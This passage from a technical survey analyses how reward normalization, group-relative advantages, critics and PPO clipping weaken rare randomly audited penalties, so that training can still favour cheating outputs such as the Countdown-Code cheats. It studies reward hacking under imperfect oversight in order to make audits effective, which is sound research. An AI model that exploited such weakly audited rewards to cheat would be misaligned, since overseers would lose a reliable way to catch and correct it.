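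*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) introduces a game in which shrinking ordinary rewards matters most. Ponglantis starts as Pong, with rewards of 1 and −1, and switches to Atlantis, with rewards about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored ten points. Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase. The paper suggests that the first large rewards probably raised the divisor so much that the agent could hardly learn from Pong any more, although it had to play Pong well to reach Atlantis. A model that must learn an ordinary skill from cheap rewards while experts occasionally record −199 could face the same problem.

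With many tasks, a separate scale for each one changes their relative weight. Hessel and colleagues trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games and gave each game its own μ and σ, so that games with large scores would not dominate. They report the median score across games as a percentage of human performance:

| Agent | Capped rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

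These figures come from games that begin with a random number of idle moves. When games began from positions reached by human players, the Pop-Art agent trained on raw rewards scored 93.7%. The paper's text gives 101% for this agent without naming a starting condition. A baseline with a separate value prediction for each game, but no normalization, did slightly worse than the ordinary baseline, so the rescaling explains the gain.

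For random audits, however, equalizing the spread of rewards across tasks would reduce the weight of the tasks with the rarest audits. Suppose experts check every output in one task and 1% of outputs in another, and the rewards are otherwise as in the running example. The spread is 0.5 in the first task and 14.1 in the second. After each task's rewards are divided by its own spread, the same expert verdict counts on average 1/28 as much in the second task as in the first.

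### The case for clipping

Clipping remained in use despite these alternatives because it works well on many tasks. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Atari games with clipped rewards, with Pop-Art and with raw rewards. Raw rewards gave very poor results, even though the training code also clipped gradients and used an adaptive optimizer. Clipped rewards clearly outperformed Pop-Art in aggregate, but Pop-Art did much better on several games, including Centipede, where the agent with clipped rewards got stuck in a poor strategy. The researchers suspect that clipping does more than control the scale of rewards, because collecting rewards frequently is a good strategy in many Atari games.

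The same study tested whether the agents' settings carried over to 28 simulated control tasks. An agent with Pop-Art and other adaptive components did much better than one with clipped rewards and the usual Atari settings. But all rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping at 1 changed none of them. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of clipping large rewards.

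Clipping helps keep training stable across tasks, and without any limit on rewards, the first audited reward of −199 may ruin the run. But the Atari results support clipping only where a model that collects frequent rewards also gets a high total. Random audits are meant for cases in which a model can collect frequent rewards by cheating.

Language-model training uses the same techniques. Hu and colleagues, who ran their experiments in the open-source training library OpenRLHF, report standardizing the reward, restricting it to predefined bounds and rescaling it for numerical stability. They do not give the bounds or the order, and the order matters for audited rewards. If a batch of 64 is whitened first, a cap at ±10 never takes effect, because no whitened reward can exceed 7.94 in magnitude. If the cap is applied first, −199 becomes −10, and the update from a batch with one audited bad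 output then pushes towards the bad output instead of away from it. The average advantage of a bad output rises from +0.69 to +0.78.

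## Group-relative advantages and loss averaging

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, whitens rewards in much smaller sets than a batch. It compares each output only with the other outputs for the same prompt, usually 8 or 16 of them. This removes the need for a critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

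### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

For each prompt, the algorithm takes four steps.

1. The policy produces K outputs, and each gets a recorded reward rᵢ.
2. The code subtracts the group's mean reward m.
3. It divides by the group's standard deviation s, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. The advantage of output i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/(s + ε).
4. Every token of output i gets the advantage Aᵢ. The code averages the loss over the tokens of each output and then over the K outputs.

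On the first update after sampling, when the policy has not yet changed, this gives the gradient

g = (1/K) · Σ (Aᵢ/Lᵢ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in output i.

Without audits, four bad outputs in the running example each get a reward of +1 and four good ones get 0. The standard deviation across these eight rewards is 0.53, so each bad output has an advantage of +0.94 and each good one −0.94. A full audit changes the bad outputs' rewards to −1, which reverses the signs of the advantages. If the experts scored the bad outputs at −10 instead of −1, the advantages would stay the same, because the standard deviation would grow in proportion to the gap between the rewards.

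Bay and Yearick prove a general version for right-or-wrong rewards. Ignoring length, the update is the difference between the average ∇ log π of the right outputs and that of the wrong ones, multiplied by √(k(K − k))/K, where k of the K outputs are right. The update depends on how many outputs are right and on which of the two rewards is higher, but not on the size of the gap between them, which inverse-probability scaling relies on.

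### Audits with centred advantages

Suppose the code skips the division in step 3. Let cᵢ be the cheap reward of output i, pᵢ its audit probability and Δᵢ the change that an audit would make to its reward. The average recorded reward is cᵢ + pᵢΔᵢ, and so the average centred advantage is

E[Aᵢ] = (cᵢ + pᵢΔᵢ) − (1/K) · Σⱼ (cⱼ + pⱼΔⱼ)

In the lemma of Li and colleagues, the audit scheme enters only through the products pᵢΔᵢ, so grouping the audits changes only the noise.

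In Countdown-Code, a cheating answer gets a reward of 1.2 and a well-formed failed answer gets 0.2. Suppose the trainer audits 28% of cheating answers and lowers the reward of those it catches to −0.8, a correction of −2. Without scaling, the average correction across all cheating answers is 0.28 × (−2) = −0.56, so cheating still gets 0.64 on average, more than an honest failure. Dividing the correction by 0.28 restores the average correction to −2 and the average reward for cheating to −0.8.

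The noise can be large when several similar cheats share a group and the trainer audits only some of them. Li and colleagues audited some of the cheats in groups from a programming task, then randomly swapped the advantages among the cheating answers within each group. The swaps left the average update unchanged, but they typically shifted the update's component in the direction that makes cheating more likely by 2.2 times that component's mean in one set of batches and 0.85 times in another. Auditing whole groups removes this source of noise because every cheat in a group then gets the same advantage.

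### What the division does to a rare correction

The lemma no longer holds once the code divides by the group's standard deviation, as the earlier example of four cheating and four failed answers shows. Each cheating answer has a 28% chance of being audited, and a caught one gets −5.94. The last column is the sum of the cheating answers' advantages divided by eight, so a positive number means the update favours cheating.

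| Cheats caught | Chance | Caught cheat | Uncaught cheat | Failed answer | Cheating total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | none | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.468 |
| 1 | 0.418 | −2.42 | +0.59 | +0.17 | −0.083 |
| 2 | 0.244 | −1.60 | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.212 |
| 3 | 0.063 | −1.20 | +0.96 | +0.66 | −0.330 |
| 4 | 0.006 | −0.94 | none | +0.94 | −0.468 |

The first and last rows match the results with no audits and with a full audit, and the last column, weighted by each row's probability, averages the +0.016 given earlier. A group with one caught cheat discourages cheating less than a fifth as strongly as an unaudited group encourages it. The caught answer's advantage is already close to −2.47, the lowest value that whitening eight rewards allows, so a larger penalty could hardly lower it further. The three unchecked cheats each get an advantage of +0.59.

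When audits are rarer, the other outputs in a caught output's group get almost equal advantages. In the running example, with p = 0.01 and a caught reward of −199, the uncaught bad outputs get +0.36 and the good ones +0.35. Experts also miss all four bad outputs in 96% of such groups. The total averages +0.44, hardly less than with no audits. Li and colleagues prove that this average always approaches the unaudited value as p shrinks, whatever reward a caught output receives. Larger groups would help, but by the same arithmetic as for a whitened batch, a half-bad group would need more than 512 outputs for the average to disfavor the bad ones.

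A caught cheat also shrinks the difference in advantage between the correct and failed answers in its group. Suppose a Countdown-Code group at p = 0.01 contains one caught cheat, three correct answers with a reward of 1.2 and four failed answers with a reward of 0.2. The advantages of the correct and failed answers differ by only 0.014, compared with 1.87 in a group of four correct and four failed answers, so training reinforces the failed answers almost as strongly as the correct ones.

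Because of the division, the average also depends on whether audits are drawn together or separately. Li and colleagues compare two schemes for a group of 16 answers with eight cheats, two correct answers and six failures. One scheme audits either all passing answers or none, and the other draws each audit separately. Both audit each passing answer with probability 0.4 and give caught cheats the same fixed reward, so the products pᵢΔᵢ are identical. If that reward is 0, the cheating total averages +0.116 with whole-group audits and +0.132 with separate ones. If it is −11.5, the averages are +0.033 and −0.149. Whole-group audits therefore do slightly better with the light penalty, but with the heavy one only separate audits make the update discourage cheating on average.

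### Outcomes that a whole group shares

Gupta found the same dependence in a setting without audits. Agents call tools during training, and some training systems store a tool's result and reuse it for other outputs in the group. If the result is random, its probabilities are still correct for each output, but the whole group shares a single draw. This changes only the correlation between rewards. In the earlier example of a safe action and a risky one that is slightly worse on average, the update towards the risky action in groups of 64 averages −0.079 with separate draws but stays positive with a shared draw.

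With a shared draw, the average update is proportional to the chance that the risky action beats the safe one minus the chance that it loses. The risky action wins 80% of the time, so training favours it even though its average payoff is lower. As more outputs are added to each group, the standard deviation of the update settles near 0.4 with a shared draw but tends to zero with separate draws.

Gupta also ran scripted outputs through unmodified caching software. The software made two tool calls instead of 32, and for a tool whose results vary, it returned the first result 16 times. This confirms that the sharing can occur in real code, although the software's designers assume tools with repeatable results, and the experiment did not involve training a model.

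Audits of whole groups follow the same rule. In a group of bad and good outputs, the bad ones get the higher reward with probability 1 − p and the lower reward with probability p, so the cheating total averages 1 − 2p times its unaudited value. For the Countdown-Code group this is 0.44 × 0.468 = +0.206, as Li and colleagues report, and at p = 0.01 it would be +0.458. The average update favours the bad outputs unless the trainer audits more than half of such groups, whatever the size of the penalty.

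The overconfident forecasters of Bereket and Leskovec also had a shared outcome, because all forecasts for a prompt faced the same yes-or-no event. If the event happens with probability q, the average advantage of a forecast is approximately

q · a₁/s₁ + (1 − q) · a₀/s₀

Here a₁ is the forecast's reward minus the average reward when the event happens, and s₁ is the typical spread of the group's rewards in that case. The terms a₀ and s₀ are the same quantities when the event does not happen. While the policy still spreads its forecasts evenly, s₁ and s₀ are similar and dividing by them does little harm. Once most forecasts lie above 50%, s₀ exceeds s₁, so losses when the event does not happen count for less. The policy then moves to more extreme forecasts, which widens the gap between the spreads and makes those losses count for even less.

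Random audits start with a far larger imbalance. In the running example of eight outputs, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.53 when experts catch nothing and 70.5 when they catch one bad output.

The damage may not show up in accuracy scores. On simulated events, the forecasters with and without the division both picked the likelier outcome with 75% accuracy. But without the division, the stated probabilities matched observed frequencies far better and ranked likely events above unlikely ones more reliably. A trainer who uses random audits might likewise see normal scores on the cheap test while the policy drifts towards outputs that experts would reject.

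### Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes two divisions from GRPO, one by the group's standard deviation and one by each output's length, and calls the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Dr. GRPO's advantages are centred, so the lemma applies and scaled audits give the full-audit gradient on average.

They dropped the standard deviation because dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, not because of audits.

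In Dr. GRPO, the contrast between right and wrong answers still carries the weight s(1 − s), where s is the success rate on the prompt. The weight is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 5%. *DisCO* (2025) describes this as a remaining difficulty bias. But the true gradient of the success rate contains the same factor, so it is not an error in estimating the average reward, and it would also be present under a full audit. A trainer may still prefer an objective that gives hard prompts more weight.

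### Averaging the loss over tokens

Programs described as GRPO can use different versions of step 4. The formula in the DeepSeek-V3 report, for example, treats each output as a whole and does not divide by its length. The table shows the push on each token in two outputs with an advantage of −1, one 100 tokens long and the other 1,000.

| Averaging rule | 100-token output | 1,000-token output |
|---|---|---|
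| Within each output, then across outputs (GRPO) | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Over all tokens together (DAPO) | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |
| Division by a fixed budget, here 1,000 tokens (Dr. GRPO) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

Averaging the loss within each output has the same effect as dividing the output's advantage by its length. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones and rewards short right answers more than long ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same incentive and reports related evidence from a simpler fine-tuning method. The model wrote longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect answers than when trained on correct answers alone.

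Liu and colleagues found the length division in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they examined, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward began rising more slowly, while with Dr. GRPO the growth stopped sooner and wrong answers on test problems were much shorter. The comparison removed both divisions at once, but the length division is the more likely cause of the extra length because it directly favors long wrong answers.

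The *DAPO* system averages the loss over all tokens together, so long, repetitive or garbled outputs get a full penalty on every token. Adding this rule raised the system's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 41 to 42, but its developers value the rule mainly because it makes training steadier.

None of these averaging rules biases the audits. The lengths are fixed before anyone decides what to audit, so they act as constant coefficients. Random audits therefore match, in expectation, a full audit that uses the same averaging. This is why Li and colleagues' proof covers token averaging.

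Dividing by length does add noise. With centred advantages, an expert who catches one bad output in the running example's group of eight raises the advantages of the other seven to about +25. Among those seven, a 100-token output then gets ten times the push per token of a 1,000-token output, so the update favours short outputs regardless of quality. Over many draws, this pressure averages to its value under a full audit, but a single catch can noticeably shift the policy's typical output length.

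### Groups whose rewards are all equal

DAPO filters out groups whose rewards are all identical. When the rewards include random corrections, whether a group is filtered out may depend on the audit draw.

In a Countdown-Code group of four correct answers and four cheats, all eight pass the weak test and earn 1.2. A full audit lowers the cheats' rewards to −0.8, which gives them centred advantages of −1, and the filter always keeps the group. If experts instead audit each answer with probability p = 0.01, they catch no cheat in 96% of cases, and the filter drops the group because all eight rewards are still equal. In the remaining 3.9%, the filter keeps the group and a cheat's advantage averages −25.4.

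Refilling the batch with new prompts still changes only the length of the average update. But if the trainer resamples the same prompt until its rewards differ, that prompt's weight relative to one the filter always keeps is 25 times what it would be under a full audit.

To save expert audits, a trainer might also filter groups by their pre-audit rewards. The filter would always drop this group, so the cheats in it would have no chance of an audit, which violates a premise of the unbiasedness proof.

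The opposite problem occurs when all eight outputs in a group cheat. A full audit gives them the same reward, so the filter drops the group. With random audits at p = 0.01, the filter keeps the group in 7.7% of cases, usually because one output was audited and got an advantage of −175 while the other seven got +25. Each output's advantage averages zero over the random audits, so the group takes up a place in the batch but adds only noise.

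Yang and colleagues show that this kind of selection distorts advantages for any bounded reward if the code updates only on groups whose rewards differ by more than a threshold. For right-or-wrong rewards, they also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the distortion. They find that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. With eight outputs and a success rate of 10%, almost all of this shortfall comes from including the answer's own reward in the group mean, which scales credit by 7/8 on every prompt, so the result is less worrying than it sounds.

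### The defence of the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to set a suitable step size for each prompt. The faster a gradient changes as the parameters move, the smaller the steps training needs. For a simplified policy and questions with one correct answer, they prove that this rate of change is at most proportional to the reward variance, s(1 − s). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lengthens the steps on prompts with low reward variance, where longer steps are safe.

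Under further assumptions, including that different prompts do not interfere with each other, the division tightens their guarantee on training speed whenever the standard deviation averages below 0.4 across prompts and updates. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and it is small on prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

Their experiments partly support this. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on grade-school mathematics, the division scored higher than mean subtraction alone after 300 updates, by about 3 points on an easier set of problems and 7 on a harder one. The gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the two methods tied. Ge and colleagues expect the division to help only while the prompts differ in difficulty, which fits both results.

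Their theory assumes exact gradients and known standard deviations. The divisor is then a fixed positive number for each prompt, so it changes the size of the prompt's update but not its direction. In that setting, the defence does not conflict with the objections to the division. The division still changes the prompts' relative weights, but Ge and colleagues offer a variant that prevents this by sampling prompts in proportion to their standard deviation before dividing by it, so that the two factors cancel on average.

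When corrections are rare and scaled, the standard deviation is no longer a reliable guide to a safe step size. In the running example of a group of eight, the policy is the same whether or not experts catch a bad output, so the same step size would suit both cases. But GRPO scales the group down 132 times more when it contains a correction than when it doesn't.

The two sides are compatible if the code fixes the divisor before the audit draw, for example by computing it from the pre-audit rewards alone or from earlier batches. With the pre-audit rewards' standard deviation of 0.53, scaled audits of the example group give the bad outputs an average total of −0.468, the same as a full audit. The code needs another divisor for groups in which every output passes the pre-audit test, because their pre-audit rewards are all the same. A caught output now has an advantage of about −326, which later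 steps of the training loop are designed to limit.

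## Value baselines learned from rare large rewards

Unlike GRPO, PPO traditionally takes its baseline from a critic, often a copy of the language model with one extra output for the predicted reward. A critic can give each token its own baseline and needs only one sampled response per prompt. But with random audits, it has to learn from recorded rewards that are mostly ordinary and occasionally very large.

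### Why a wrong baseline is harmless on average

A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇ log π averages to zero. This also holds for each token. If h is the prompt and the tokens written so far, the baseline b for the next token can be any function of h, even a poor estimate of the expected reward, without changing the average gradient.

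*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for a baseline to use information beyond h, which is that the information is independent, given h, of the token the policy is about to choose. A reference answer and the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt meet this condition, but the output's own reward and later tokens do not.

A bad baseline still adds noise. The average squared advantage is

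E[(r − b)²] = Var(r) + (b − E[r])²

In the running example, where half the outputs are bad, the recorded reward has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 198.25. Using +0.5, the mean without audits, as the baseline instead of −0.5 raises the average squared advantage by only 0.5%. Using −50, which a critic might predict just after training on a caught output, makes it about 13 times as large.

A good baseline barely reduces the noise, though. Even when a critic correctly predicts −1 for bad outputs, the average squared advantage is still 198. Almost all the noise comes from the audit draw, which the critic cannot predict from the text.

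In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure critics by explained variance, the share of the variance in rewards that a critic's predictions account for. They prove that a critic gives less noisy advantages than a constant baseline only when this share is positive. The perfect critic above has an explained variance of 0.0013.

Their experiments show that noise from a critic can matter even without bias. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic's predictions were worse than a constant guess for about the first 150 training steps, while gradients were large and the success rate stayed low. When the researchers added random noise to a trained critic on another game, performance fell steadily as the noise grew.

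Pan and colleagues therefore use the critic only for groups in which its explained variance is positive, and the group mean otherwise. This method reached a 60% success rate on Sokoban, against 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. With random audits, however, the test could reject a correct critic. Suppose a group has four bad and four good outputs, and the critic correctly predicts −1 near the end of each bad output and 0 near the end of each good one. In 96% of such groups, experts catch none of the bad outputs, so the explained variance is −3 and the code discards the critic. If they catch one, the explained variance is +0.006 and the code keeps it.

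The trainer can reduce audit noise without violating the independence condition by deciding which outputs to audit before the policy writes them, and telling the critic but not the policy. The correct baseline at the start of an output is then −99.5 if an audit will follow and +0.5 if not. This reduces the variance from 198.25 to 99.25 without adding bias.

### How a critic can bias the update

Bias enters when the critic's predictions replace part of the reward. Generalized advantage estimation, which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced, does this through a parameter λ between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end and later rewards are not discounted, the advantage of token t is

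Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the change in the critic's prediction when one token is added, except the last, which is the reward minus the final prediction. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave the reward minus the baseline. With a smaller λ, some intermediate predictions remain, which is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the first token settles whether the output will be bad or good, k more tokens follow, and the critic predicts the same value U after each token until the end. The first token's advantage is then

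A = λᵏ · r + (1 − λᵏ) · U − b

Here b is an ordinary baseline, but U depends on the token just chosen, so errors in U do not average out. If the critic has been trained on too few audits and predicts +1 for bad outputs and 0 for good ones, the average advantage of choosing the bad output exceeds that of the good one by 1 − 2λᵏ. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, this difference is positive whenever 14 or more tokens follow, and training then favours the bad output. A recorded reward of −199 that arrives 100 tokens later contributes only −1.2 to the first token's advantage.

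If the critic correctly predicts −1 for bad outputs, bootstrapping keeps the average advantage correct and removes most of the noise. With 100 further tokens, the audit draw adds a standard deviation of only 0.12 to the advantage of a bad choice, compared with 19.9 without bootstrapping. The critic in effect spreads the rare penalty over all bad outputs, but this works only if it has learned the mean of the recorded rewards.

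In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) suggest λ = 1 for the critic's training targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages, a combination that *VAPO* (2025) builds on. They argue that any critic can be used this way without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the prediction before the current token, not the predictions after it. Venkatraman and colleagues accordingly treat λ below 1 as biased unless the critic is exact.

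Yuan and colleagues also report that a wrong critic changed what the model learned. They initialized the critic from a reward model, which gave low scores to unfinished answers. Early tokens therefore received advantages that were too high, and the model's answers became shorter. Training the critic first on a fixed policy, together with using the separate λ values, raised PPO's score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0. A verifier scored every answer in that work. With random audits, a critic initialized from the cheap judge would start by predicting +1, as in the example.

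A λ very close to 1 may be a reasonable compromise. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with 1. At that setting, a token 8,192 tokens before the final reward still receives 40% of it, and in the example the sign reverses only after about 6,200 tokens.

Even with λ = 1, a critic causes bias if the trainer fits it to a batch before computing that batch's advantages, because each prediction moves towards the output's own reward. In the extreme case, the critic memorizes the −199, the caught output gets an advantage of zero, and training doesn't correct it. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore compute advantages before training the critic. They also propose TETHER, a baseline that mixes the critic's prediction with the leave-one-out mean, using a weight set only from earlier batches. The switch in *EVPO* uses the current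 group's rewards, so it violates the condition for an unbiased baseline.

Some implementations attach the critic to the policy network, so both train the same inner layers. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) notes that the two objectives can interfere with each other and that it is unclear how to balance them. The gradient of a squared error is linear in the target, so the critic's average gradient on the shared layers is the same as under a full audit, but individual gradients are very different. If the critic predicts −1, its error is +2 for an unaudited bad output and −198 for a caught one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for prediction but poor for improving the policy. *DNA* (2022) uses separate networks and illustrates the interference with a network that learns two curves, one up to 100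 times noisier than the other.

### What the critic learns from a few enormous targets

The table shows the value that a critic would eventually assign to a bad output under different training methods, if it recognizes such outputs. Under a full audit, every target is −1, and a critic trained with any of the first five methods learns −1.

| Training method | Learned value of a bad output |
|---|---|
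| Squared error | −1 |
| Absolute error | +1 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | +0.99 |
| Huber loss, threshold 10 | +0.90 |
| Squared error on squashed targets | +0.59 |
| Squared error with targets limited to ±10 | +0.89 |
| Value-loss clipping at 0.2, batches of 64 | about +0.88 |

Suppose 99 of every 100 targets are +1 and the other is −199. A critic trained with squared error learns the mean, −1, because each target pulls the prediction in proportion to its distance, and at −1 the 99 pulls of +2 balance the one pull of −198. With absolute error, each target pulls equally hard at any distance, so the critic learns the median, +1. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold d and linear beyond it, which limits each pull to d. The prediction then settles at 1 − d/99 for thresholds up to 198, and it reaches the mean only when the threshold is at least 198.

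In a simulated robot task, *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that critics performed about equally well whether they were trained towards the mean or the median. This is weak evidence about audits, where the mean and the median have opposite signs.

Squashing compresses large targets before the critic learns them. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, use

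h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

In the example, h(1) = 0.424 and h(−199) = −15.13, so the average squashed target is 0.99 × 0.424 − 0.01 × 15.13 = 0.269. Undoing h gives +0.59. At an audit probability of 10%, the result would still be slightly positive. Pohlen and colleagues prove that their method learns the correctly squashed values if h is linear or the environment is deterministic. Here h is nonlinear, and random audits make the reward random even when the text is fixed. Pop-Art avoids this problem because its rescaling is linear.

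Dann and Thangarajah keep the training targets small while preserving the mean. They split each reward into pieces between −1 and 1, train a separate prediction for each piece, and add the predictions with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. A reward of −199 becomes seven pieces of −1 followed by one of −0.5625. For bad outputs, the first piece averages 0.98, the next six −0.01 each and the last −0.0056, and their weighted sum is exactly −1. The last prediction has a weight of 128, however, so small errors in it cause large errors in the sum.

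PPO implementations often also clip the critic's loss:

loss = max[(V − R)², (V_clip − R)²]

R is the target, V is the new prediction, and V_clip is V limited to within ε of the prediction before the update. Once V has moved ε towards a target, that target contributes no gradient. With ε = 0.2, a caught bad output can lower the prediction by at most 0.2 per batch. A batch of 64 contains no caught bad output 72% of the time, and the prediction then rises by up to 0.2 towards +1. If training moves the prediction as far as clipping allows on every batch, the prediction averages about +0.88.

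*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) found that value clipping helped on some game maps, and suggested that it may help only when the critic's estimates are very noisy. Random audits create such noise, so a trainer might well turn value clipping on. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that value clipping can conflict with other normalization. Training converged either with scaled rewards and value clipping, or with normalized and clipped rewards and advantages, but the paper advises against mixing these methods.

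Critics with a fixed output range have a similar limit. Venkatraman and colleagues train theirs to predict a probability of success between 0 and 1, which suits right-or-wrong rewards. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) have a language model reason about a partial answer and then give a score from 0 to 10, which they convert to the same range. If the trainer clips audited rewards to this range, a bad output gets 0.99. If it instead rescales −199 to +1 onto 0 to 1, the true values of bad and good outputs become 0.99 and 0.995, and both round to a score of 10. A categorical critic, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of reward levels, can recover the mean only if its levels reach down to −199.

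Some recent critics are designed to reduce the influence of unusual rewards. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) predicts a distribution of rewards with a Huber loss and compresses its lower tail to dampen "noisy negative deviations". Trained on noisy dialogue rewards, its model averaged 86.8% accuracy, against 85.2% for PPO and 28.8% for GRPO. *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) limits how much information about the text reaches the critic's prediction, so that the critic fits less of the noise. Its dialogue agent improved from 85.9% to 88.1%, while PPO and GRPO collapsed.

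In both studies, the noise came from reward models or automatic labels that were often wrong. An audited reward of −199 would look like the same kind of outlier, even though it reflects the expert's judgment. Suppressing it in the critic would do no lasting harm with λ = 1, but could remove most of the penalty with bootstrapping.

### How many audits a critic needs

If a critic learns the average recorded reward of n bad outputs, the standard error of its estimate is 19.9/√n. The critic needs about 800 bad outputs, eight of them audited, before it predicts better than a constant baseline of −0.5. Since half the outputs are bad, this takes about 1,600 outputs, or 25 batches of 64. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take about 79,000 outputs, and ten times as many if only 5% were bad. The policy changes during this time, and the critic may have to learn about each kind of trick separately.

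Venkatraman and colleagues train their critic for 20 updates before policy training starts, with batches of 64 or 128. With batches of 64, the critic trains on at most 1,280 outputs. In the running example, about six of these would be audited bad outputs, and the average recorded reward for bad outputs would still be positive in about 12% of runs. If 5% of outputs were bad, there would be a 53% chance that experts had caught none of the bad ones.

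A larger critic may not solve this. Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a fixed policy and found similar errors at every size, with large differences between random seeds. Their reasoning critic had lower errors, which fell further with size. A policy trained with it averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 49.9% with a leave-one-out baseline, but training took roughly twice as much compute as ordinary PPO. In these experiments, every finished answer received a right-or-wrong reward.

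A leave-one-out baseline needs no training and is unbiased from the first batch, but it is noisy. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that its standard error is 0.19 for groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards and a 50% success rate. With the running example's audits, the standard error is 5.3, and the variance of the group's gradient is about a seventh higher than with no baseline. Even a perfect critic used with λ = 1 could remove little more than that extra seventh, unless it could also predict which outputs the experts would audit.

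*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) computes more detailed baselines without a critic for agents that act over many steps. It compares actions that different attempts took in the same state, such as the same web page. This improved results over GRPO by more than 12% on a household task and 9% on a shopping task. If audits are rare, however, most of these smaller comparisons would contain no expert correction.

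## PPO ratio clipping

Generating outputs is slow, so trainers usually take several gradient steps on a batch before sampling a new one. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that produced the samples, and PPO ignores some tokens whose probability has changed too much. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO inherit this rule.

### The clipped objective and its four cases

For one token, let A be the advantage, ρ the probability ratio and ε the width of the allowed range, usually 0.2. PPO maximizes

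L = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest edge. The denominator of ρ is fixed, so ∇ρ = ρ ∇ log π, and the first term has the gradient Aρ ∇ log π. Outside the range the second term is constant and has no gradient. The token therefore contributes only if the first term is the smaller one.

Suppose ρ is 1.5. With an advantage of +1 the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2, so the minimum is the constant and the gradient is zero. With an advantage of −1 they are −1.5 and −1.2, so the minimum is the first term and the gradient survives. The same comparison below the range gives the opposite result:

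| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Aρ ∇ log π | Aρ ∇ log π | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | Aρ ∇ log π | Aρ ∇ log π |

A token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen enough under a positive advantage or fallen enough under a negative one, but it still contributes if its probability has moved the other way.

### How clipping limits a large advantage

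PPO clips the probability ratio, though this is often misread as shrinking large advantages. On the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient is A ∇ log π for any A. The advantage of −326 from the GRPO example would therefore be unchanged on that step, and the average over audits would still be correct.

Clipping acts on later steps. In this example, the one-parameter policy starts with a probability of 0.5 for the bad output and trains repeatedly on a single bad output with a learning rate of 0.01. The table shows the bad output's ratio after each step.

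| Advantage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| −25 | 0.938 | 0.876 | 0.816 | 0.758 |
| −100 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| −100, no clipping | 0.755 | 0.550 | 0.406 | 0.311 |

An advantage of −100 moves the probability ratio past the clipping boundary in one step and then has no further effect. An advantage of −25 takes four steps to reach almost the same ratio, and an advantage of −1 would take 83 steps and stop at a ratio of 0.798. Once all three have crossed the boundary, the advantage of −100 has lowered the probability by about 24% and the advantage of −1 by 20%.

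This cap is approximate because the rule checks the ratio before a step but does not limit the step's size. With a learning rate of 0.2, the advantage of −100 would take the ratio to about 0.0001 in a single step.

Inverse-probability scaling works only if one caught output can outweigh 99 uncaught ones, which is impossible if both can move the policy only to the edge of the clipping range. Suppose the trainer takes enough small steps on each batch of 64 outputs to reach that edge. The probability of the bad output then rises from 0.5 to about 0.6 after a batch in which no bad output is caught, and falls to about 0.4 after a batch in which at least one is. Since 72% of batches contain no catch, the average is 0.545, whereas a full audit would give 0.4 every time.

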